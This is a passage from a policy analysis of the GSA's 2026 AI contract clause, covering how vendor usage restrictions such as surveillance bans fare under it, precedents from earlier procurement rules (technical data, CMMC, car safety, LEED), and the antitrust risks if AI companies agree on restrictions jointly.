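The March draft made the main contractor responsible for every company behind the AI system, including companies that were not its subcontractors. Tillipman warned that this could expose a small firm with little leverage over a large developer to claims under the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages and lets whistleblowers sue. Whistleblowers would tend to sue the firm that held the contract, even though the developer controlled the model.

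Civil liberties groups were more worried about political pressure on what models produce. In the summer round of comments, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Upturn and the Center for Democracy & Technology signed a joint letter criticizing the neutrality requirements, according to Will. EFF's legal director, Corynne McSherry, did not object to the government testing models for bias, but was concerned that officials could call almost anything "ideological content" and then refuse to work with the company that produced it.

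A defender of the March draft could argue that most agencies lack the expertise to negotiate AI terms one contract at a time, so a strong default protects them. Tillipman considers this the best argument for the draft but thinks it would be better to build that expertise. The argument supports the draft's rules on data, testing and switching suppliers. It gives much weaker support to the lawful-purpose license, because an agency can tell without special expertise that a vendor forbids a use it wants.

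### What GSA changed

The second draft, of June 17, dropped the lawful-purpose license and the ban on refusals. The new license was limited to the contract's scope and covered only features that the vendor sells commercially, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The second limit helps a cautious vendor because, if its commercial product comes with a safety filter, an agency would struggle to argue that the license entitles it to a version without one.

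GSA also narrowed the clause from AI in general to large language models that process government data. The Professional Services Council, an association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower license but still wanted more time to comply and a workable rule for developers of open-weight models (PSC, 2026). Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the clause.

GSA's official notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), left open whether the agency would proceed by deviation, by formal rulemaking or both. GSA chose a deviation. In late September, after receiving more than 75 comments over the summer, it added the final clause, effective October 19, to its memo on the overhaul of its regulations.

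The final text is easier on contractors. Will reports that the clause applies only when the government buys AI, not when a contractor uses AI internally. Contractors have to pass it on only to subcontractors that handle government data, and must use "best efforts" to vet those that supply AI. If an agency ends an order because the contractor broke the clause, the contractor pays at most 25% of the order's value toward the cost of shutting the system down. Fully open models, whose developers publish their code and data as well as their weights, are exempt from some of the rules on foreign control, but models with only open weights are not.

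The neutrality rules lasted longer than the lawful-purpose license. GSA cut most of the "unbiased AI principles" and now asks vendors for "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity. But it can still request documents about the principles and test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Will quotes Tillipman's reaction to the cuts, "Hallelujah", and the caution that GSA could do only so much while an executive order required the principles. No comparable order backed the lawful-purpose license, and GSA dropped it after little more than three months. The order probably explains much of the difference, though GSA may also have found the license harder to defend as a commercial term. A restriction on government use would also be more likely to last if an order or statute required it.

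The drafts also protected records that revealed "government usage context", but GSA had not defined the phrase. *The Most Important Phrase in GSA’s Revised AI Clause Has No Definition* (Tillipman, 2026) gives the example of a burst of activity at one agency, which might tell a vendor what the agency was working on. The vendor would decide inside its own systems whether such a record was protected, and might have used or deleted it before anyone asked. Tillipman proposed asking whether the record exists because the government used the system, and whether it shows how the government works, alone or combined with other records. GSA put nearly the same test into the final clause.

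A ban on "domestic mass surveillance" would need at least as careful a definition. The agency would be the first to judge whether its own conduct violated the ban, perhaps in a classified program, and if the term were undefined, it could decide that almost nothing qualified.

### Does a vendor's usage policy survive the final clause?

The final clause takes precedence over conflicting vendor policies, terms of service and click-through agreements, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The March draft had similar wording but a different effect, because it also contained a license for every lawful purpose, so any restriction on a lawful use conflicted with it. Neither Wiley nor Will mentions that license, or the ban on refusals, among the changes GSA made after June. Without them, the clause does little to define what an agency may do with a model, so most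 use restrictions don't conflict with it.

Suppose the small company that sells the VA a document analysis tool has a license that repeats the developer's ban on profiling individuals. If the VA orders the tool for summarizing benefit claims, neither the standard clause nor the order mentions profiling, so the ban still applies. The VA would breach the license by using the tool to profile veterans.

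If the VA's order describes profiling as part of the work, it conflicts with the ban in the license, and the order would probably prevail. GSA's older ranking of documents puts the description of what the agency is buying above the vendor's license. The June license would lead to the same result, since it covers the scope of work in the order. The company can still refuse the order, and it should, because its agreement with the developer does not allow profiling.

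Vague orders are the difficult cases. If the VA orders "analysis of veterans' records", it could argue that profiling is a kind of analysis. The company could answer that its license only specifies which kinds of analysis it sells. The company would have a good chance of winning, because judges generally try to read contract documents as consistent before deciding that one overrides another. An agency that wants a use the vendor forbids is therefore better off naming that use in the order.

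That moves the competition to the scope of work, where an agency can write "any lawful use" and see which vendors accept. A vendor that insists on its own policy loses the order to one that doesn't, as it would have before GSA wrote the clause.

Vendors have less power to add restrictions after the award. Under the commercial terms GSA adopted in 2018, a vendor may revise its license alone only if the change is not material, and a change that significantly reduces the government's rights needs both signatures. A vendor can loosen its policy for an agency at any time, but needs the agency's consent to add an important new restriction.

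Vendor terms about data and testing are more likely to be overridden, because the clause covers those subjects. A license that forbids customers to run automated tests would conflict with the government's right to assess the model. So would one that lets the vendor use customers' prompts to improve its products, since the June draft barred that use of government data. The limits on data use may also affect use restrictions indirectly, because developers usually enforce usage policies by looking for suspicious patterns in customers' prompts. The June draft let vendors use government data only to perform the contract, provide support, or serve another purpose that the contracting officer had authorized in writing. Checking whether the VA was profiling veterans might not fit any of those purposes. The ban on profiling could then remain in force without the developer having any permitted way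 to detect violations.

### What the clause leaves open

The March draft would have pushed AI companies toward the outcome in which each drops its restrictions and earns 20. The final clause leaves them free to keep or drop their restrictions, with the same incentives as before. It mostly standardizes vendors' duties, which do little to discourage undercutting.

The seven-day notice requirement shows why. A vendor that loosens a filter to please an agency reports the change to that agency, but not to the vendor's rivals or the public. The requirement also covers changes that degrade a model's performance, so a vendor that tightens a filter may have to give notice if the model then refuses more requests and the agency considers that worse performance.

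The agency can respond by suspending its use of the model. The June draft allowed this only until the vendor had fixed a performance problem, but the final text allows it "at any time". This power protects an agency from a product it no longer trusts. An agency could also use it to pressure a vendor over restrictions, since a long suspension reduces the vendor's sales in any contract that charges by use. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Will that an official could still try to "force the hand of a vendor" by reading the clause's accuracy wording broadly, though Anex-Ries thought the final version left much less room for this than the drafts had.

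The GSA clause is still useful to anyone who wants to restrict government use of AI, because it already solves several drafting problems. It includes an instruction to contracting officers, a rule that it overrides the vendor's paperwork, and a definition of which subcontractors it covers. To limit the government's own use, GSA would need to add a paragraph listing the uses the government gives up and a sentence preventing individual orders from revising that paragraph. The new paragraph would also have to override the scope of work in an order, since the current clause overrides the vendor's documents but not the agency's.

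Such a paragraph could reach a large part of the civilian market. According to Alston & Bird, GSA designed the clause for its government-wide contracts, including the schedules and a program for professional services called OASIS+. Tillipman expected other agencies to copy it, and private buyers may too. In *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, Zava (2026) recommends that companies borrow the clause's terms on testing a replacement model before they lose access to the old one. But the clause does not govern the Pentagon's own agreements with AI companies, where the dispute over surveillance and weapons arose.

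GSA planned to add the clause to its schedule contracts through Refresh 34 on November 6, 2026. In late November, Zava still described the clause as a deviation, with formal rulemaking to follow. GSA set no dates for that rulemaking when it issued the clause, but it has promised another round of public comment. Anyone who wants the permanent version to limit the buyer could propose wording then.

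## What do earlier defense and civilian purchasing rules show?

GSA's AI clause took effect only in October 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how it affects what vendors offer. The table compares four sets of purchasing rules with longer records: the Pentagon's rules on contractors' data, its cybersecurity clauses, a 1964 law on federally purchased cars, and green-building rules in California cities.

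| Rule | Whom it restrains | Effect on undercutting | What it relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical data and software | The government, when it shares a contractor's data | Agencies can't demand extra rights, but contractors can volunteer them | A statute, and contractors with money at stake |
| Cybersecurity | The vendor | Little while contractors vouched for themselves | Outside checks, which the Pentagon has put off |
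| Car safety | The vendor, and the agency's choice of car | Prevented it for the required features | A ban on buying anything else |
| Green building | The city, when it builds | Probably prevented it on city projects | A certificate that already existed |

### Has the government accepted standard limits on itself before?

The data rules are the closest precedent, because they limit what the buyer may do. Suppose a company develops a valve and sells it to the Navy. The Navy wants the manufacturing drawings so that another firm can make cheaper spares, and the company wants to keep them from its competitors. Under the U.S. Code's *Proprietary Contractor Data and Rights in Technical Data*, the government's rights to the drawings depend mainly on who paid to develop the valve. If the government paid for all of it, the government may use the drawings and disclose them to anyone. If the company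 paid for all of it, the company may restrict their release outside the government. If both paid, they negotiate the government's rights.

The defense supplement to the FAR turns these principles into standard grades of rights, which mean the same thing in every contract.

| Grade | Usual case | What the government may do |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | The government paid for development | Use and disclose the material for any purpose |
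| Government-purpose | Both sides paid | Use it internally, and share it with other firms for government work but not for their commercial business |
| Limited (technical data) | The contractor paid | Use it internally, but not release it or manufacture from it, with some exceptions |
| Restricted (noncommercial software) | The contractor paid | Run the program on one computer at a time and keep backup copies |

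If the company paid to develop the valve, the Navy gets limited rights to the drawings and can't give them to a rival manufacturer. The law makes exceptions, such as for information needed to operate or maintain the valve. The government may also release the drawings for an emergency repair if it notifies the company and forbids the recipient to pass them on.

An AI clause could treat military emergencies the same way, letting a commander act first and requiring the Pentagon to notify the vendor afterwards. This would not delay an operation, unlike the real-time call that Emil Michael objected to, but secrecy could still prevent the Pentagon from giving notice.

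The grades are easy to standardize because they depend on who paid for an item, such as the valve, and an accountant can usually work that out. The two sides therefore don't need to bargain over the principle each time. No similar fact could determine whether an agency may use a model for surveillance, so drafters of an AI clause would have to choose the limit themselves and apply it to every vendor.

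### Do the data rules stop contractors from undercutting one another?

With a few exceptions, the statute bars the Pentagon from making a contractor give up rights in technical data as a condition of winning a contract or having its bid considered. The Pentagon also may not require the contractor to leave the protected item out of its offer. Hegseth's January memo ordered nearly the opposite for use restrictions. If Congress applied the statute's rule to those restrictions, the Pentagon could not reject Anthropic's bid merely because Anthropic refused to allow domestic surveillance.

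But the statute only forbids the government from demanding a contractor's data rights. A competing valve maker can still volunteer its drawings, and may win by doing so, because defense rules let officials consider how restrictions on data would affect the government when they compare bids. The Pentagon can also negotiate to buy extra rights if it needs them to develop another source of supply. A clause that set one limit for every vendor would go further than the statute, because an agency could not accept a looser offer.

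The defense supplement's long-standing policy is to buy commercial software under the license that ordinary customers get, unless the license conflicts with procurement law or does not meet the user's needs. GSA's AI clause, by contrast, overrides vendor terms that conflict with it.

As written, the commercial policy favors AI companies, whose ordinary licenses already restrict use. A test based on who paid for development would also favor them, since Bowne notes that private industry funds most AI development, which was not the case for many earlier military technologies. The statute also presumes that a commercial product was developed at private expense.

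None of these rules protected Anthropic's restrictions. An agency that wants to analyze Americans' data can say that a license forbidding the analysis does not meet its needs. The statutory bar covers technical data, which in defense procurement law does not include software itself. The Pentagon also made its 2025 awards through other transaction agreements, where these rules do not automatically apply.

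### Why does the military put up with limits on data?

The main reason is probably that the limits protect intellectual property and do not affect what the military can do in the field. If the valve is part of a missile, limited rights may force the Navy to buy expensive spares from one company, but the Navy can still fire the missile at any lawful target. A ban on using AI for surveillance would rule out a type of operation. The data rules therefore show that the government will accept a standard limit on its own conduct, but they are much weaker evidence that it would accept one on military operations.

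Contractors also have good reasons to watch for violations. If the Navy leaks the drawings, a competitor may start selling copies of the valve, and the company loses sales. But if an agency uses an AI company's model for forbidden surveillance, the company may lose nothing and never find out.

The government has looked for ways around even this tolerated limit. In December 2024 Congress told the Pentagon to set up a process for reverse engineering certain parts when it lacks the technical data or the right to use that data for manufacturing. This can reduce the value of the contractor's rights without violating them. Open models would give an agency a similar way around a restriction on AI use.

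### Is a uniform clause enough if nobody checks?

The Pentagon's main cybersecurity clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires contractors that handle certain sensitive but unclassified information to protect it and report cyber incidents within 72 hours. Contractors had until the end of 2017 to meet a standard with 110 security requirements. For years, the Pentagon mostly relied on their own statements that they had met it.

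Suppose two machine shops bid on a contract with a clause requiring security controls. The work would cost either shop 90, and the controls add 8. A shop that installs the controls loses money if it bids below 98, but one that signs the contract and ignores the clause can bid 91 and still make a profit, so the clause gives the less honest shop an advantage.

A 2019 audit by the Pentagon's inspector general suggested that this was a problem. Auditors found security gaps such as weak passwords and missing multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. They also found that contracting offices had no process for verifying a company's security before awarding it a contract. The auditors examined only a few companies closely and did not choose them at random, so their findings can't be used to estimate a failure rate for the whole industry.

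The Pentagon responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which adds assessments to the existing duties. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) describes its three levels. Level 1 has 15 basic controls, Level 2 has the 110 requirements, and Level 3 adds another 24 for the most sensitive work. Phase 1 began on November 10, 2025, and lets companies assess themselves at the first two levels. In Phase 2, due on November 10, 2026, many Level 2 companies would have needed a certificate from an independent assessor.

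Under the change, the Pentagon expected 35% of its suppliers to need an outside assessment and only 2% to qualify for Level 2 by assessing themselves, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2025). Companies would have had to repeat the assessment every three years. Subcontractors that handled the protected information would also have needed an outside assessment if the main contractor did, so a company could not have avoided the check by moving the work to a cheaper supplier.

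In July 2026 the Pentagon suspended Phase 2 of its CMMC cybersecurity requirements before it began. *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (SC Media, 2026) reports that government research had suggested the requirements would drive many businesses out of defense work. The estimated cost of compliance for small businesses was more than $7 billion. *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that there were also too few assessors.

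A request for comments drew more than 1,100 responses, and over half supported the pause (SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback*, 2026). This is unsurprising, since the responses came from contractors affected by the program. A company that had already paid for certification would have had more reason to object, because the pause spared its competitors the same expense.

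The program is still in Phase 1. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that a task force set out short- and medium-term steps to fix it in late October. Meanwhile, the original duties remain in force (Alspach, *CMMC*, 2026), and the Pentagon relies on self-assessments and some evaluations by government staff. Self-assessments may still overstate contractors' compliance. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) describes two August 2026 surveys by companies that sell security products and services, which found that contractors' confidence was growing faster than their ability to prove compliance. Both companies profit when contractors worry about compliance, but the auditors had found much the same weakness in 2019.

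An AI use restriction would require checks on the agency, and also on the vendor's filters. If the agency alone certified that it had not used a model for domestic surveillance, its promise would be as unchecked as the machine shop's. The costs that stopped Phase 2 would be a smaller obstacle, because hundreds of small manufacturers would not have to rebuild their computer networks and assessors could concentrate on a few AI developers and the agencies that use their models.

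### What did the 1964 car law do?

Before the 1960s, American carmakers had little incentive to compete on safety. *An Analysis of Industry Responses to Federal Regulations in Safety Requirements* (Bunch and Kubacki, 1978), a study for the federal road safety agency, reports that carmakers thought safety features depressed sales and that buyers would not pay for them. A manufacturer that added padding and stronger door latches risked higher costs than its rivals for no gain. The AI companies in the earlier example face a similar problem when they keep their restrictions.

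*Public Law 88-515* (1964) barred the U.S. federal government from buying passenger vehicles for its own use unless they had the safety devices required by the General Services Administration. As a result, no agency could accept a cheaper car without the devices, and no manufacturer could win an order by leaving them out. A fixed AI clause would also need to restrict what agencies can buy.

The car law is a poor precedent for limiting how the government uses what it buys. It controlled which cars the government bought, but not where officials could drive them. It also exempted vehicles for military field training, combat and tactical purposes. An AI clause with a similar exemption would not cover many of the uses at issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

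The law gave industry time to adapt. GSA had a year to publish its first standards, which would take effect one year and 90 days after publication. *Standard safety devices for automotive vehicles* (Federal Supply Service, 1965) came out on June 30, 1965, and took effect on September 28, 1966. By that October, GSA required 26 features, according to a British minister's answer in Parliament (Hansard, 1966).

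### How did the features reach ordinary buyers?

Before the government's rule took effect, General Motors decided to make six optional features standard on all its 1966 models, including rear seat belts and padded dashboards. This is weak evidence that government purchases changed the market, because Time's *Autos* attributes the decision to demands from Congress for safer cars in general. Carmakers were also discussing a plan to fit seat belts to all new cars before the 1964 law, according to Automotive Fleet's *Hotline News* (1963). The discussions followed an offer from Ford that some competitors considered a publicity move.

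GSA's purchasing rules had a clearer influence through legislation. In September 1966 Congress passed *Public Law 89-563* (1966), which required safety standards for cars in general, and Time reported that they would be mandatory starting with the 1968 models. Officials had only a few months to write the first standards, so they borrowed heavily from GSA's rules. Bunch and Kubacki trace 16 of the original 22 standards wholly or partly to those rules.

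GSA had a standard for impact-absorbing steering columns in the cars it bought. In a crash, a rigid column could drive the steering wheel into the driver's chest. Manufacturers had spent more than eight years developing the safer columns, and General Motors already fitted them to all its cars. The new safety agency rewrote GSA's standard as a rule for all manufacturers. Purchasing did not create the technology, but it gave regulators wording they could use quickly.

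That also limits how much credit the 1964 law deserves. Bunch and Kubacki report that the industry accepted the first general standards partly because cars already had most of the features. Their account of the industry's views relies on a consultant who had worked for the manufacturers' association, but according to the British answer, most of GSA's 26 features were also already common in British-built cars. Without GSA's work, Congress would probably still have required many of the same features, though perhaps later.

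Government buyers also had less power than the law might suggest. In 1968 GSA told a Senate subcommittee that it might switch to compact cars, and possibly to foreign ones. Walberg (1968) reports that the main difficulty was a $1,500 legal limit on the price of a sedan, and that GSA was also getting too few bids. An agency can insist on certain terms only if it will pay enough for some supplier to accept them.

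The purchasing standards did not keep moving ahead of the general ones. In 1970 the National Transportation Safety Board studied who should set car safety standards in *Roles of General Services Administration and Department of Transportation*. It advised GSA to "again undertake" advanced standards for federal cars, above the minimum for everyone else, and wanted regulators to learn from the results. The purchasing law is still in force, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 40, §17102*.

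### Did green-building rules change private construction?

The car history has no comparison group, so we can't tell what manufacturers would have done without the law. *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) better measures a purchasing rule's effect on private customers. It studies California cities that required their own new buildings, but not private developers', to meet an environmental standard. Most of these policies used LEED, a private certification system that awards points for a building's design and environmental performance.

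Simcoe and Toffel's data covered 735 cities from 2001 to 2008. Cities with green-building policies were larger, richer and better educated than the others, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. Simcoe and Toffel instead matched 26 of the cities with policies to 180 cities of similar size and with a similar share of Toyota Priuses among registered cars, a sign of environmental taste. They left out the four biggest cities, which had no good match. They also matched 80 neighboring cities without a policy to 291 others to see whether the effects crossed city borders.

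| | Cities with a policy | Neighboring cities |
|---|---|---|
| Extra private buildings registered for LEED, per year | 2.1 (30%) | 0.15 (12%) |
| Extra professionals with LEED accreditation, per year | 9.2 (22%) | 0.7 (10%) |

Each percentage is a yearly gain relative to the matched group's average total over the whole period. Registration is only a statement of intent to seek the certificate, but few registered buildings seem to have failed to get one.

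The evidence is stronger for neighboring cities than for the cities that adopted the policies. When Simcoe and Toffel followed the same cities over time, the effect on private building in the policy cities was still positive but no longer statistically significant, perhaps because there were only 26 of them. The effect in neighboring cities remained significant. However, professionals there were earning the accreditation faster even before the policies began, which could be due to public discussion of a coming policy or to some other local trend.

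Simcoe and Toffel think the policies broke a deadlock. Developers did not want to commit to LEED until local architects and contractors understood it, and those professionals did not want to study for the LEED exam until they could see demand. A city that promised to build green gave them a reason to start. The private response was no larger in cities with stronger environmental preferences, which counts against the idea that the policies simply made people aware of LEED.

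A use restriction in an AI contract might solve a smaller deadlock of this kind. Few people now know how to check whether a government customer is respecting a limit on surveillance, because few contracts would pay them to do it. A standard clause requiring such checks would create steady work for people with this skill, and private customers could then hire them too. The shortage of CMMC assessors shows that it can take longer to get enough qualified people than a government's timetable allows.

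The city policies restricted the cities as well as their builders, since each city gave up the option of a cheaper conventional building. But the added cost was small. Registering a project cost about $450 to $600, certification cost $2,000, and the extra design and paperwork came to roughly $30,000 for a typical building. LEED buildings also rented for 3% to 5% more in several studies, and some used less energy, so developers had a reason to copy the cities even without pressure. An agency that gives up surveillance gets no such return, and a company would accept limits on its own AI use only if it cared about them or had something to gain from promising them.

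### Would limits on government use spread to other customers?

Simcoe and Toffel caution against applying their results where the government buys only a small share of the product. Government was a large buyer in construction, where federal, state and local governments accounted for 26% of American spending on building maintenance and repair. The Pentagon's share of the AI market looks far smaller.

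The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had ceilings of $200 million each. In "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it", Benjamin Todd (October 2026) put the two companies' combined annualized revenue (a recent period's sales scaled up to a full year) at $100 billion by July 2026. If the Pentagon had spent the full $400 million in one year, that would have been 0.4% of the companies' annualized revenue.

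The comparison understates total government demand because it leaves out civilian agencies, purchases through contractors such as Palantir, and the classified-network agreements of 2026. But even if all government business were ten times the two ceilings, it would be only 4% of the companies' revenue. Neither company would be likely to change its terms for other customers just to satisfy one of that size.

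AI companies also have less reason than carmakers to treat all customers alike. A carmaker saves money by putting the same dashboard in every car, while a software company can give each customer a different license at almost no extra cost, as Anthropic did for defense and intelligence agencies. Technical safeguards may spread more easily than contract terms, since a developer that trains a model to refuse a task may not want to maintain a second version. But the Pentagon's interest in models that seldom refuse suggests a large customer may still ask for one.

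Many of the limits would have little effect on private customers. A supermarket has no use for autonomous weapons, and a ban on domestic surveillance by the government would not restrict how the store handles its shoppers' data. If Congress wanted to protect people from private surveillance, it could write a law using definitions tested in the contract clause, as it did with GSA's car standards in 1966.

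If weaker restrictions drove away 1% of the business in Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic would together lose $1 billion a year, more than twice the combined ceilings on their Pentagon contracts. On those figures, a company whose customers care about restrictions would do better to keep them than to undercut its rivals. A company might still drop them because it expects military sales to grow, or because it believes in military work.

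It might also fear punishment. The several billion dollars that Anthropic expected to lose in 2026 was many times the value of its Pentagon agreement, so the government may influence AI companies less through its own purchases than through its power over their other customers.

Other public bodies are the customers most likely to adopt the same limits. In California, cities that bordered a green-building city but had no policy of their own registered about 23% more government buildings for LEED per year than similar cities elsewhere. State and local agencies can buy information technology through GSA's schedules, so a federal clause could reach them directly. If a state police force ordered a model this way, the standard text might include the surveillance limit, but the limit would bind the force only if the drafters had defined the buyer to include state agencies.

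## May AI companies agree on restrictions among themselves?

Governments set the purchasing rules for cars, buildings and contractors' data. AI companies could try to get a similar result sooner by agreeing on restrictions among themselves, but American antitrust law makes that risky.

Suppose four AI companies agree that none of them will sell to the Pentagon unless the contract bans mass surveillance of Americans. The pact would stop them from competing for contracts by loosening their limits on surveillance, even if the Pentagon opposed the ban. In the earlier two-company example, a pact like this would keep each company at 50 rather than let both fall to 20.

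Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a federal law from 1890, prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the section only to unreasonable restraints. A violation also requires an agreement between separate businesses, and the pact is plainly one. As the customer, the United States could sue for three times its losses. If the pact forced the Pentagon to spend an extra $20 million on a substitute, the companies could owe $60 million, and the government could collect all of it from one of them.

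The Justice Department can also bring criminal charges, though it generally reserves them for price-fixing, bid-rigging and dividing up customers. Its strike force on collusion in public purchasing won a jury conviction for bid-rigging in the third quarter of 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026). An open pact about surveillance looks quite different from bid-rigging, though a secret promise not to bid would resemble it much more closely.

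### Would a court consider the companies' reasons?

Courts use two main tests for agreements between competitors. Under the per se rule, some agreements, such as price-fixing, are automatically illegal, even if the companies can show that the agreement did no harm. Under the rule of reason, which covers most other agreements, a plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can then point to a benefit for competition, and the plaintiff can respond that the companies could have achieved that benefit in a less restrictive way.

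*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) applies these tests to a different plan, for AI companies to stop developing certain models after one fails a safety test. A formal agreement to pause could be illegal per se because it limits output. Felstead thinks a looser design, in which each company signs separately with a common auditor, would be easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still reduce another's output. Notification duties, verification and penalties make a pause more likely to hold, but they also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. A surveillance pact has the same problem, since the companies would want proof that nobody had signed a weaker contract.

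Government lawyers could call the surveillance pact an output limit too, because the companies withhold their models until the Pentagon accepts their terms. The companies would answer that they are willing to sell as much as the Pentagon wants if it agrees to the restriction on surveillance.

AI companies that agreed on restrictions would find some support in *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986). Dentists had agreed not to send patients' X-rays to insurers, who wanted them to check claims. The Supreme Court did not apply the per se rule, which it said it had mostly kept for boycotts meant to hurt a competitor. The dentists still lost. The justices reasoned that customers suffer when sellers refuse to compete over what a service includes, just as they do when sellers refuse to compete on price. This is probably the closest precedent for an agreement among AI companies, because the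 dentists withheld something a customer wanted without fixing a fee.

Under the rule of reason, the first dispute would be over whether the Pentagon's remaining suppliers could replace the four companies. By May 2026, at least eight companies had agreements for its classified networks. The four companies' best argument would be that the pact keeps cautious suppliers in the market, giving the Pentagon more bidders. The government could reply that a cautious company is free to insist on the ban by itself, and that requiring its rivals to do the same gives the Pentagon less choice.

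### Why did safety fail as a defense for engineers?

The companies would want to argue that competition makes suppliers drop limits that protect the public. The National Society of Professional Engineers tried a similar argument. Its ethics code banned competitive bidding, so a member could not discuss fees until the client had chosen an engineer. When the Justice Department sued, the society said bidding on price would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public.

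In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defense as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The justices held that Congress had already chosen competition, so they did not decide whether price competition made bridges less safe. Competitors may therefore defend a restraint by showing that it improves competition, but not by arguing that competition itself is dangerous.

The facts of *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) are even closer to the pact, because the customer was a government. The District of Columbia paid private lawyers $30 an hour in court and $20 out of court to defend people who could not afford a lawyer. In 1983 about 100 lawyers who regularly did this work agreed to take no new cases until the District raised the fees. The courts soon ran short of defense lawyers, and within weeks the District raised the fees to $35.

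The lawyers argued that higher fees would give poor defendants the representation they were constitutionally entitled to. The Supreme Court accepted that the old fees might have been too low, but held that the boycott was illegal price-fixing. Three justices objected to using the per se rule because the boycott also expressed a political view. They thought the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, should have had to prove that the lawyers had market power.

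### Does it matter that the AI companies aren't asking for money?

The AI companies could best distinguish their case from the trial lawyers' by arguing that they are not seeking a higher price. This might spare them the per se rule, but it would not make the pact legal. The dentists were not seeking more money either, and they still lost. In *Paramount Famous Lasky Corp. v. United States* (1930), film distributors had agreed to rent films to cinemas only under a standard contract with compulsory arbitration. The Supreme Court held that this violated the Sherman Act, although the distributors still competed on price.

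The companies could also argue that their motive was political. In 1966 Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, began boycotting white merchants to demand racial equality. The Supreme Court held in *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982) that the First Amendment protected the nonviolent parts of the boycott. But in the trial lawyers' case, the Court refused to extend this protection to competitors who, unlike the residents, stood to gain financially from their boycott.

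It is less obvious whether the AI companies would gain. They would not receive a higher fee, but in the two-company example, each company is 30 better off keeping the restrictions than undercutting, because it avoids damage to its reputation and staff. A government lawyer could cite that difference as evidence that the pact benefits the companies. The companies could reply that the pact only saves them from acting against their principles, and that the Court did not have that kind of profit in mind.

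Even a boycott with no commercial benefit can be illegal. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, an American dockworkers' union refused to handle Soviet cargo. In 1982 the Supreme Court held that the refusal broke labor law despite its political purpose. Antitrust law has different rules, so the decision does not settle whether AI companies may agree on restrictions, but it makes *Claiborne* a weaker defense for them.

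AI companies' concern for outsiders would not help them much, because the engineers also claimed to be protecting outsiders, such as people who drive over a badly designed bridge. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies where the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people outside the transaction. That argument suits an out-of-control AI system better than surveillance, a more familiar harm that legislatures have long regulated.

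The companies might also argue that their pact would prevent only sales for an illegal purpose, since the Pentagon itself has said that mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal. But in the dentists' case, the Court said that the possible illegality of a practice does not by itself justify collusion among competitors to prevent it. The Pentagon's statement would be more useful in reducing damages, because the government could hardly claim that it lost money by being unable to buy AI for illegal surveillance.

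None of these cases has the same facts as the pact. A court would probably apply the rule of reason and find against the companies, and a careful lawyer would advise them not to test the pact in court.

### What can each company do on its own?

Companies that want a surveillance ban have several other options, and most are much safer than a pact.

| Conduct | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
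| One company refuses to sell without the ban | Very low | It has agreed with no competitor |
| A company publishes its restrictions | Low | The risk rises if the statement invites rivals to join in |
| Several companies separately refuse | Low to moderate | A court may infer a hidden agreement from other evidence |
| Companies jointly ask Congress to require the ban | Very low | Joint lobbying is lawful |
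| Companies jointly ask an official to put the ban in one contract | Uncertain | Courts disagree about lobbying a government buyer |
| Companies jointly refuse to sell until an agency adopts the ban | High | The trial lawyers did nearly the same thing |

Anthropic's refusal in February 2026 was independent, so it raised no problem under Section 1. Other companies could have refused after seeing it. Courts call this conscious parallelism and do not treat it as an agreement by itself. They look for further evidence of an agreement, such as private contacts between executives or conduct that would be foolish for a company acting alone.

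The payoffs in the earlier example show how a court might reason about conduct that looks foolish for a company acting alone. A company that loses 60 by dropping its restrictions has a good reason to keep them whatever its rivals do. A company that loses only 30 gives up 20 by keeping them. If it keeps them anyway, it might value its reputation more than outsiders think, or it might have an understanding with its rivals. A record of its own reasons, written before it knew what the others would do, would help it answer an accusation of collusion.

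Public statements can also lead to antitrust lawsuits. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow AI development together. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind responded in agreement the same day, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots filed a proposed class action, arguing that an agreement to slow down makes their subscriptions less valuable.

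The complaint alleges that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*), and it relies on no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The alleged confirmation was a statement by OpenAI's policy chief that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver, which the plaintiffs present as a sign that the companies knew the legal risk.

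The companies may well defeat these claims, because agreeing with a rival's essay is not the same as agreeing to limit one's products. But the case suggests that executives should state use restrictions as their own company's policy, as in "We will not sell without a ban on surveillance." Adding "if our competitors also refuse" would invite those competitors to agree. The Google and OpenAI employees who urged their companies to stand together in February 2026 did not create a pact, since they could not commit their employers, but an exchange of promises between the companies' executives would have carried much more legal risk.

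The government could make it safer for companies to refuse separately by publishing the use restrictions in its contracts. Each company would then know what its rivals had signed without asking them.

### May the companies lobby together for a clause?

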